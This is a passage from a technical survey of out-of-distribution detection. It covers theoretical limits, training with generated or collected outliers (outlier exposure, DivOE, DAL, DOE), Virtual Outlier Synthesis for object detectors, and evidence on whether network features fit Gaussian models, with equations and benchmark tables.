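One can prove that no learner succeeds on every pair of distributions by finding, for each learner, one pair on which it fails. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses a pair in which an OOD input lies in a gap too narrow for the sample to reveal. There is no reason to think that a natural class such as foxes is distributed like that. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the definition in effect lets an adversary choose the data, whereas benchmarks have no adversary. They suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and they propose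 studying average risk instead. But an average requires weights for the possible kinds of OOD data, and choosing those weights would again be an assumption about the data.

The theorems show that learning from ID data alone cannot guarantee that a detector will work on all OOD data, however large the network or the training set. Fang and colleagues write that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". Any method's freedom from distributional assumptions, like that of nearest-neighbour detection, therefore covers only the ID data.

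High benchmark scores do not contradict this, because they are evidence about the OOD collections in that benchmark and carry over to other data only to the extent that those data are similar. Low scores do not confirm the theorems either. An AUROC of 60% on near-OOD data could come from overlap, from features that have lost the relevant difference, or from a badly chosen $q$, and only experiments can tell these apart. The positive theorems are limited in practice because they require a known gap or known smoothness constants, and when these describe the OOD data, they cannot be confirmed from ID data alone.

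Li and colleagues attribute a cat-and-dog classifier's error on an airplane to the training objective, and they reject the view that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult". Their position is compatible with the theorems, which limit what a learner can guarantee from ID data alone. People can recognise that an airplane is neither a cat nor a dog, but they have seen many things besides cats and dogs, so their ability does not contradict the theorems.

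## Experiments with collected outliers and early generated ones

The choice of training outliers affects what a classifier learns, and the theory does not specify which to use. Early experiments used images generated by neural networks and images from existing collections.

### Generating images at the edge of the ID data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, generated outliers during training. (The same four researchers later proposed the Mahalanobis score.) Their classifier minimises

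$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, applies to outliers and is zero only if the classifier's prediction is uniform. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$.

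Lee and colleagues first tried this loss on two clusters of points in a plane, with 100 random outliers. When the outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed confident in regions well outside the clusters. When the outliers came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters, even when tested across the larger square. Lee and colleagues concluded that outliers near the ID data are the most useful, and suggested that the effect of training at the boundary might spread to everything beyond it.

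To produce such outliers as images, they modified a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. The modified loss is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

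The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which draws the generated images towards the ID data. The first term penalises the generator for images that the classifier labels confidently, which pushes the images away from the middle of each class. Together, the three terms should place the images at the low-density edge of the ID data. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn, and the classifier uses the generated images as outliers.

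With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a CIFAR-10 classifier flagged 14.0% of the scene images in LSUN after ordinary training and 39.1% when trained this way. For a classifier of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the figure rose from 46.3% to 98.9%.

These gains are hard to interpret because the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was only 80% accurate and had an AUROC of 40.7% against LSUN, worse than chance. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each OOD collection to tune the training settings, so the test outliers were not entirely unseen. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reran the published code with its default settings, a stronger network and one model for all OOD collections. In this setup, the GAN raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100.

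### Gaps in the boundary

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) questions whether the generator finds the boundary. Lee and colleagues had shown generated points all around two clusters in a plane, but their classifier had already trained on outliers from the surrounding area, so it could guide the generator to the right places. When the classifier had not trained on those outliers, Vernekar and colleagues got points close to the clusters, but the points covered only part of the clusters' edge, even after much tuning. They suggest that the loss rewards the generator for finding places where the classifier is uncertain, but does not force it to find all of them. They expect coverage to be worse for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

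*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same gap. It generates outliers by making small changes to each training example instead of using a GAN, and this method produced a closed boundary in a toy problem.

Covering the whole boundary with outliers would not be enough either. Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers by hand all around both clusters, and the classifier was still highly confident about many points further out. Uniform predictions at the boundary do not stop one logit from growing faster than the others far from the data, an effect that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. Outliers at the boundary therefore need not lower confidence further out, although Lee and colleagues had hoped they would.

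Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a "reject" class for outliers, so that the logit that grows fastest far from the training data can be the one for rejection. This worked on two-dimensional data. Lee and colleagues had already tried an extra class on images, in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. It flagged 99.6% of the house numbers but none of the LSUN scenes.

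### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure, which keeps essentially the same loss but replaces the generator with large image collections. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where $x'$ is an auxiliary outlier. The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It differs from the KL term of Lee and colleagues only by the constant $\log K$, so it has the same effect on training. With ten classes, a uniform prediction costs 2.30. A prediction of 99% for one class, with the rest shared equally among the other nine, costs 6.12, because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero.

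Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images, a value that hardly affected classification accuracy. They fine-tuned a trained classifier with outliers for ten passes over the ID data. For the small-image datasets, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and removed the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are labelled subsets of that collection. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, without the images in ImageNet-1K.

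They then tested each classifier on several other OOD datasets, using maximum softmax probability as the score. The averages below are AUROC because their FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class, low-resolution subset of ImageNet, and Places365 is a dataset of scene images.

| ID data | Training outliers | AUROC without exposure | AUROC with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
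| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |

In the direct comparison with the GAN, exposure to real outlier images reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6% and 69.3% for generated ones. Outlier exposure also works with scores other than confidence. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 15.8%. Training it to give outliers lower density raised this to 75.8%. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, the same training raised the AUROC only from 52.4% to 68.5%.

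### Does exposure carry over to unseen outliers?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the classifier learns cues that generalise to new kinds of outliers. Their SVHN classifier, which had seen only natural pictures as outliers, became better at flagging emojis and letters. However, it had little room to improve, since its AUROC on emojis and other icons was already 96.4% without outlier exposure.

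In their other experiments, ID images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The diversity of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes to 85.1% with 30, and further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made a negligible difference.

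Lee and colleagues had already found a case in which training on real outliers made a classifier worse at detecting a different kind. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the outliers, and it learned to flag 99.8% of house numbers. But it flagged only 10.5% of LSUN scenes, compared with 14.0% when trained without outliers. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as the outliers flagged all of the scenes. It apparently learned from photographs of objects to reject natural images in general, while the CIFAR-10 classifier learned little about scenes from digits.

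Results from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, allow a more demanding test. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers and tested it on two collections of similar-looking pictures. One consisted of shrunken ImageNet pictures from classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, and the other was CIFAR-100. The nearest-neighbour detector, which uses no outliers, had an AUROC of 86.3% on both. Outlier exposure reached 97.8% on the ImageNet pictures but 90.4% on CIFAR-100. Exposure thus carried over to new classes, but much better to those from the same source as the training outliers. The shared cue could be as shallow as the way the pictures were shrunk. (The nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 was worse on CIFAR-100, 64.5% against 40.7%, so the two collections may not be equally hard.)

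More recently, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attribute this to how different the digits are from natural images. In their experiments, exposure also reduced accuracy on ID images, and reduced it more on images with covariate shift.

### How near the training outliers are

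If detectors fail mostly on near-OOD inputs, near outliers are an obvious choice for training. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares outliers at different distances from CIFAR-100, taken from SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a GAN. The GAN's loss rewarded images that looked similar to CIFAR-100 pictures but on which six separately trained classifiers disagreed. The researchers then discarded images on which the classifiers disagreed too much or too little. In the paper's ImageNet examples, images made this way are unrecognisable because they contain fragments of real objects in an odd arrangement.

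They trained two kinds of network with each set of outliers. These are the AUROC values for one of them, a Wide ResNet:

| Training outliers | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-10 | Against Tiny ImageNet | Against generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| SVHN | – | 83.0% | 82.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | – | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 87.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% | – |

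The generated images helped most in every comparison, even against SVHN's house numbers, which look nothing like them. The order of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is less certain. Against Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 was the better source of outliers by only 0.2 points here, but by 3.1 points with the other network, a ResNet-50. The generated images' advantage may come partly from diversity rather than nearness, because the generator learned from pictures of 100 classes, while CIFAR-10 has 10.

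Exposure to real outliers raised AUROC against the generated near-OOD images by less than 2 points (last column), whether the outliers were digits or pictures of objects.

Near outliers are also not best for every purpose. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, their detector improved on the hardest inputs but became slightly worse at detecting noise. For text classifiers, however, making the outliers more similar to the ID text improved detection significantly. With less similar outliers, the network could separate the two by superficial differences in format.

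The nearer a collection of outliers is to the ID data, the harder it is to keep ID images out of it. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) measured the effect by mixing CIFAR-10 images into the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. AUROC against Places365 was 95.6% when half of the outlier set was clean, but 88.5% when only 5% was. Ordinary outlier exposure is vulnerable because its penalty is largest for confident predictions, so the mislabelled ID images have the strongest influence. Replacing the logarithm in the penalty with the first few terms of its Taylor series, which stay bounded as a probability approaches zero, raised AUROC in the 5% case to 95.8%.

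Recent work has not settled which outliers to use. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods for road scenes, notes that these methods use different outlier collections and that little research has examined how the choice affects results. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen collections may not match the fine distinctions in near-OOD tasks.

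Taking outliers from the same source as the ID data does not guarantee good detection either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. Plain outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 85.8% and FPR95 of 69.2% on other collections. The paper's method, which learns subspaces of the features, improved FPR95 to 63.6% but lowered AUROC to 80.8%.

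### Stretching a limited set of outliers

According to *AP-OOD* (2026), it is hard in practice to find training outliers that fully represent those met in use. Three methods from 2023 try to narrow this gap during training. Each looks for changes to the outliers that make the classifier perform badly, then trains it on the altered outliers.

DivOE alters the pixels. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, leave some of the outliers in each batch unchanged and replace the rest with harder versions. If $\ell(x)$ is the outlier exposure penalty and a batch of $n$ outliers has a fraction $r$ to alter, the loss on outliers is

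$$\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\ell(x)+\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}}\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta)$$

The change $\delta$ may not exceed a fixed size per pixel. To find it, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the penalty, which makes the classifier more confident about the outlier. Altering every outlier can make detection worse, so the originals are still needed. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-100, DivOE reduced average FPR95 from 27.7% to 24.8%.

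DAL considers whole distributions of outliers. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. They minimise

$$R_{\text{in}}(w)+\alpha\sup_{W(D',D_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\big[\ell_w(x)\big]$$

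Here $w$ is the network's weights, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the classification loss on ID data, and $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the distribution of auxiliary outliers. The classifier has to do well on the worst distribution $D'$ within a distance $\rho$ of $D_{\text{aux}}$. In practice, the algorithm searches for a change to each outlier's features and penalises the size of the change.

The DAL paper proves a bound on the resulting error. One of its terms is proportional to

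$$\max\{W(D_{\text{out}},D_{\text{aux}})-\rho,\,0\}$$

so the guarantee worsens with the distance between the training outliers and the OOD inputs met in use. Increasing $\rho$ shrinks this term, but it also makes the worst case harder to learn. The distance to $D_{\text{out}}$ is unknown during training, so the bound does not tell anyone how large $\rho$ must be. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers for CIFAR-100, DAL reduced average FPR95 from 43.1% to 29.7%.

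DOE changes the network's weights instead of the outliers. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, a change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the input:

$$W(I+\alpha A)z=W(z+\alpha Az)$$

DOE therefore searches for a change $P$ to all the weights that makes the outliers harder. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{in}}(W)+\lambda\max_{\lVert P\rVert\le1}\Big[L_{\text{aux}}(W+\alpha P)-\min_{W'}L_{\text{aux}}(W'+\alpha P)\Big]$$

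where $W$ now stands for all the weights and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the average penalty on the outliers. The bracket measures how much worse the network does than the best possible weights would do under the same change. Finding those best weights each time would be too slow, so the algorithm estimates the difference from the size of a gradient. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 45.7% with outlier exposure to 25.4% with DOE. Random changes to the weights already reduced it to 32.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on finding the worst case.

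The later papers reran DOE and got much smaller gains. All three used CIFAR-100 as ID data and mostly the same test collections. Their FPR95 values were:

| Source | Training outliers | Outlier exposure | DOE | Paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DOE paper | Tiny ImageNet | 45.7% | 25.4% | (DOE) |
| Wang and colleagues, DAL paper | 80 Million Tiny Images | 43.1% | 41.0% | DAL: 29.7% |
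| Zhu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 27.7% | 30.7% | DivOE: 24.8% |

DOE's advantage of 20 points shrank to 2 in the DAL paper, which has the same first author, and became a disadvantage of 3 in the DivOE paper. DOE still had the better AUROC in the DivOE paper, 93.1% against 91.9%, but it lowered classification accuracy from 75.4% to 71.4%. Results for plain outlier exposure also differ by 18 points between papers, which is more than the gain that either DAL or DivOE reports. Each new method's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained.

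On near-OOD inputs, the improvements in AUROC were small even in the original papers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, DOE raised AUROC from 90.4% with plain outlier exposure to 91.9%, and lowered FPR95 from 53.6% to 41.6%. DAL raised AUROC from 94.2% to 94.3% over the same baseline method, and lowered FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.5%. The AUROC of plain outlier exposure was 3.8 points higher in the DAL paper than in the DOE paper, which is more than either new method added. The two papers trained their networks differently, but the DAL paper also used 80 Million Tiny Images, the Collection from which CIFAR-100 was drawn. Its classifier may therefore have been trained on other pictures of the classes that were supposed to be unseen.

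## Experiments with outliers sampled from a Gaussian model of features

Du and colleagues developed Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) mainly for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and assign a class to each box. An OOD detector then has to assess each box instead of the whole picture, since the same street scene can contain a familiar object, such as a car, and an unfamiliar one, such as a moose.

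They chose features over pixels partly because features have fewer dimensions. In their main experiments, the detector already reduces each box to a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sampling from a simple distribution fitted to these vectors also avoids the difficulty of training a GAN.

### The algorithm

VOS leaves the first two-thirds of the detector's training unchanged, because early features do not separate the classes well enough to fit a distribution to them. It adds steps to every iteration after that.

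For each class, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors, 1,000 per class for the PASCAL-VOC dataset. New vectors push out the oldest, so the queues keep up with the features as training changes them. From the queued vectors $h_i$ with classes $y_i$, VOS computes the same class means and shared covariance matrix as the Mahalanobis score:

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\hat\mu_k)(h_i-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}$$

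VOS then draws 10,000 vectors per class from the Gaussian $N(\hat\mu_k,\hat\Sigma)$ and keeps only the one with the lowest density as the virtual outlier $v$.

Because $v$ is a feature vector, it enters the network at the last layer, which computes its logits as $f(v)=W^{\top}v$. VOS turns these into an energy,

$$E(v)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{f_k(v)}$$

where the learned weights $w_k$ compensate for some classes being much more common than others. A small network $\phi$ converts the energy into the log-odds that the input is OOD. The extra loss is

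$$L_{\text{unc}}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

with $x$ standing for real ID objects. It is low when $\phi$ is large for virtual outliers and strongly negative for ID objects. VOS adds 0.1 times this loss to the ordinary detection loss.

At test time, the score of an object is its estimated probability of being in-distribution:

$$S_{\text{VOS}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}$$

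As long as $\phi$ increases with energy, this ranks objects exactly as the weighted energy does. The virtual outliers affect the result only by changing what the network learns.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are two features and two classes. Class A has mean $(-3,0)$, class B has mean $(3,0)$, and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best classifier for these data has logits $f_A=-3x$ and $f_B=3x$, where $x$ is now the first feature. With all $w_k$ equal to 1, the energy score $-E$ is 9 at the mean of either class.

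Half of the samples from class A lie within 1.18 of its mean, while the furthest of 10,000 typically lies about 4.4 away. It can be in any direction:

- At $(-3,4.4)$, directly above A, the energy score is 9, the same as at the mean.
- At $(-7.4,0)$, on the side away from B, it is 22.2, so the outlier looks more in-distribution than almost any real example.
- At $(1.4,0)$, it is 4.2, but this point is only 1.6 from the mean of B, and more than a quarter of B's own examples lie further out.

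In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023), Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues point out that a sample that is unlikely for class A may be quite likely for class B. Training on it as an outlier would then penalise the network for accepting ordinary examples of B. They instead model the features of all classes together with a normalizing flow, an invertible network, so that a sample with low density is unlikely for every class.

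The first two points present a different difficulty. Training should lower the score at both, but because the logits are linear, tilting them to lower the score above A raises it below A. More generally, $-E$ is a convex function of the features, so the average score of two opposite points is never lower than the score halfway between them. The average score over all directions therefore cannot fall as the distance from the class mean grows.

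If the features of a class were Gaussian, its virtual outliers would therefore score at least as high on average as its real objects, whatever the last layer's weights. Training can separate them in the intended direction within a class only by relying on ways in which the real features are not Gaussian.

### The same procedure with 512 features

A two-dimensional picture is misleading about where the outliers fall. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 features. If each direction is measured in units of its standard deviation, the squared distance of a sample from its class mean is the sum of 512 squared standard normal numbers. This sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, so nearly all samples lie close to a radius of $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$. The density is highest at the mean, but the region around it has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.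 Of 10,000 samples, the closest to the mean is at a radius of about 20.

| Number of features | Typical radius | Radius of the least likely of 10,000 samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.09 |

With 512 features, the virtual outlier is only about 12% further out than a typical ID example. Drawing a million samples instead of 10,000 would increase this to about 15%. The outlier is still outside the level set containing 95% of the ID probability, which has a radius of 23.8. But the margin is spread over all 512 directions, so along any one of them the outliers look like ID data stretched by 12%.

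Suppose the features of an unknown class are shifted from those of a known class by 5 standard deviations in one direction. Their typical radius is $\sqrt{512+25}\approx23.2$, which is inside the level set. Roughly one virtual outlier in 250,000 would be that far out in that direction. VOS makes about 120,000 outliers when training on PASCAL-VOC, one for each of 20 classes in each of the last 6,000 iterations, so the network has to extrapolate to the unknown class from outliers in other directions.

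VOS also places all its outliers on the outer side of the shell, so it provides no OOD examples closer to the class mean than ordinary ID examples are.

Kumar and colleagues' objection is much weaker in many dimensions if the Gaussian model is exact, because an outlier in a random direction from the mean of class A is almost certainly even further from the mean of class B. However, they also compared likelihoods on real PASCAL-VOC features, where the Gaussians from VOS separated real objects, background and synthetic outliers much less clearly than their flow did.

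The last layer makes the margin even harder to detect. Du and colleagues' detector has 1,024 features and 20 classes, so its logits retain only 20 directions of the feature space. In those directions, the virtual outliers have about 18% more variance than Gaussian ID features from the same class. No score computed from the logits could then separate the two with an AUROC above about 64%, although the radius in the full feature space separates them almost perfectly.

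### Results on object detection

Du and colleagues trained one detector on PASCAL-VOC (VOC), which has 20 everyday classes such as person, dog and chair, and another on BDD-100k, a collection of driving scenes with ten classes. For OOD data they used images from MS-COCO and OpenImages, and tried to exclude any that contained ID objects. Each cell in the table gives the result on MS-COCO, then the result on OpenImages.

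| ID data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Energy | 56.9% / 58.7% | 83.7% / 83.0% |
| VOC | Mahalanobis | 96.5% / 96.3% | 59.3% / 57.4% |
| VOC | GAN outliers | 60.9% / 60.0% | 83.7% / 82.7% |
| VOC | VOS | 47.5% / 51.3% | 88.7% / 85.2% |
| BDD-100k | Energy | 60.1% / 55.0% | 77.5% / 79.6% |
| BDD-100k | Mahalanobis | 57.7% / 60.2% | 84.9% / 86.9% |
| BDD-100k | GAN outliers | 57.0% / 50.6% | 78.8% / 81.3% |
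| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.3% / 35.5% | 86.9% / 88.5% |

VOS improved on the energy score in every case and did not make the detector worse at finding known objects. With MS-COCO as OOD data, its FPR95 was about 13 points lower than with GAN outliers on both ID datasets. On BDD-100k, its AUROC was only about 2 points higher than that of Mahalanobis distance, and VOS's results there had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.1 points over three runs.

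Du and colleagues also tested VOS on whole-image classification with CIFAR-10. VOS reached an average AUROC of 94.1% on one network and 95.3% on another, compared with 91.9% and 94.5% for the energy score. All six OOD collections consisted of textures, house numbers or scenes, so this experiment did not test near-OOD detection.

### Ablations

Du and colleagues replaced the virtual outliers with other kinds, using VOC as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data:

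| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Blends of ID objects in pixel space | 61.2–64.0% |
| Background boxes | 63.5–77.3% |
| ID features with added noise | 66.7–68.0% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real objects from OpenImages (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

Most substitutes made detection worse than using no outliers. Among the artificial ones, only plain Gaussian noise helped, achieving nearly half of VOS's gain over the energy score without a model of the class features. Real outliers still did best, by 1.5 points.

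The form of the loss also affected detection. Treating virtual outliers as an additional class lowered AUROC on VOC to 85.3% and raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3%. The hinge loss that Liu and colleagues had used with energy scores was only slightly worse on VOC but raised FPR95 on BDD-100k by 10 points. Sampling outliers one layer earlier lowered AUROC by less than a point on either dataset.

The VOS paper chose the other settings without looking at the OOD test data, using VOC pictures with added speckle noise as OOD data instead. The noise is a covariate shift rather than a semantic one. AUROC was 83.4% with 1,000 vectors in each class's queue and 77.0% with 50. With 50 per class, VOS has 1,000 vectors in total to estimate a covariance in 1,024 dimensions, so the estimate has no spread in some directions. Starting the extra loss after 2,000 iterations instead of 12,000 lowered AUROC to 78.6%.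 Increasing its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered AUROC to 57.5% and also made ordinary object detection worse.

Keeping the ten least likely samples per class instead of one reduced AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%. Distance from the mean can hardly explain this drop, although Du and colleagues attribute it to a looser density threshold. In 1,024 dimensions, the tenth least likely of 10,000 Gaussian samples is less than 2% closer to the mean than the least likely one. The number of outliers changed along with the threshold, and FPR95 rose and fell irregularly between 55% and 76% across the settings, which suggests considerable noise.

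### Repetitions and a cleaned benchmark

Lee, Park and Kang (2026) reproduced the main results in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. They reran the published VOS detectors and got AUROC values within about a point of the originals. They also applied the nearest-neighbour score to an ordinary detector. It did worse than VOS on VOC but better on BDD-100k, where its AUROC was 90.1% against 86.5% for VOS on MS-COCO and 90.8% against 88.7% on OpenImages.

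*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the benchmark has flaws. Despite Du and colleagues' checks, Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of the OOD pictures and dining tables in 142, although both are VOC classes. AUROC and FPR95 also ignore any unknown object for which the detector draws no box. In one combination, BDD-100k with OpenImages, an ordinary detector drew no box in 59% of the OOD pictures.

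They removed the overlapping pictures, added new ones for VOC and sorted the VOC tests into near and far. Near objects include zebras, which resemble the known horse class, and foxes, which resemble dogs. For BDD-100k they kept the OOD pictures in one group, which they call "farther" because driving scenes differ so much from them.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, energy | AUROC, VOS | FPR95, energy | FPR95, VOS |
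|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | MS-COCO, near | 86.5% | 90.0% | 45.5% | 44.6% |
| VOC | MS-COCO, far | 82.3% | 89.1% | 56.2% | 44.9% |
| VOC | OpenImages, near | 81.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| VOC | OpenImages, far | 81.8% | 86.0% | 52.6% | 49.1% |
| BDD-100k | MS-COCO, farther | 72.4% | 84.8% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages, farther | 73.3% | 88.1% | 60.3% | 38.5% |

VOS helped least on near objects, where it raised AUROC by about 3 points and left FPR95 almost unchanged or slightly worse. On the "farther" pictures it raised AUROC by 12 to 15 points. However, AUROC on MS-COCO was higher for near objects than for far ones, so near objects were not harder to detect overall.

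Some of VOS's gain may come from differences between the datasets rather than between classes. Lee, Park and Kang cite an analysis by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025) in which VOS's advantage largely disappeared when the ID and OOD objects both came from MS-COCO.

### Do real features fit the Gaussian model?

Like the Mahalanobis score, VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a single Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. If the "person" class includes both close-up faces and distant pedestrians, one Gaussian has to fit both. Du and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a two-dimensional projection in which the VOC classes form separate clusters, but this does not show whether the clusters are Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions.

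*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) also assumes that the features follow a Gaussian model. Under that assumption, it proves that a detector based on such a model performs as well as one that uses the true density of the features.

Early tests of the Gaussian assumption disagree about where in a network it holds. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that a shared covariance did not fit even the final layers of a very simple network. With a separate covariance for each class, Gaussians fitted the features just before the last layer but not features from earlier layers. *Igeood* (2022) applied a normality test to each feature of a DenseNet and found roughly the reverse, with the clearest departures from normality just before the last layer. Testing features one at a time is lenient,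 because features that each look Gaussian need not be jointly Gaussian.

Features that come out of ReLU units have an obvious mismatch, since they cannot be negative and Gaussian samples can. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 resemble only the positive half of a Gaussian. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, compared several distributions on three networks and four datasets. After the first layer, Gaussians fitted poorly and distributions with longer tails fitted much better. Pairs of features were nearly unrelated in their normal range but tended to be very high together. Discarding the highest values destroyed classification accuracy, so the extreme values that a Gaussian model treats as improbable carry much of the information about the class.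 (These fits did not separate the classes, and a mixture of Gaussians can also have a long tail, so they are weaker evidence about any one class.)

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests the Gaussian model most directly. Gaussian features in many dimensions should have nearly constant length within a class, for the same reason that samples concentrate in a shell. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier with 1,024 features, lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. But the features of a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

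Detection followed the same pattern. On NINCO, a set of OOD pictures with ImageNet classes removed, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the augreg network, although SwinV2-B was the better classifier. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD inputs, including pictures of a single colour, which produce little activity in the network. An OOD input with a smaller distance than most ID inputs lies inside the shell, where VOS places no outliers.

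Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians. This lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD collections, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three models got worse. Two of them were trained with augreg, and their features already fitted the Gaussian model well.

They also measured how far the variance of each class departs from the shared variance. The mean squared relative deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, a typical difference of about 50%, and 0.05 for the augreg network, a typical difference of about 22%. Differences of this size matter for VOS because its margin is so small. If the variance of a class is 50% above the shared value in all directions, its standard deviation is 22% larger, and with 512 features its real examples have a typical radius of 27.7. The virtual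 outliers for that class, at a radius of 25.4, then lie closer to the mean than most of its real examples. If the variance is 50% below the shared value, the outliers lie almost 60% further out than typical examples.

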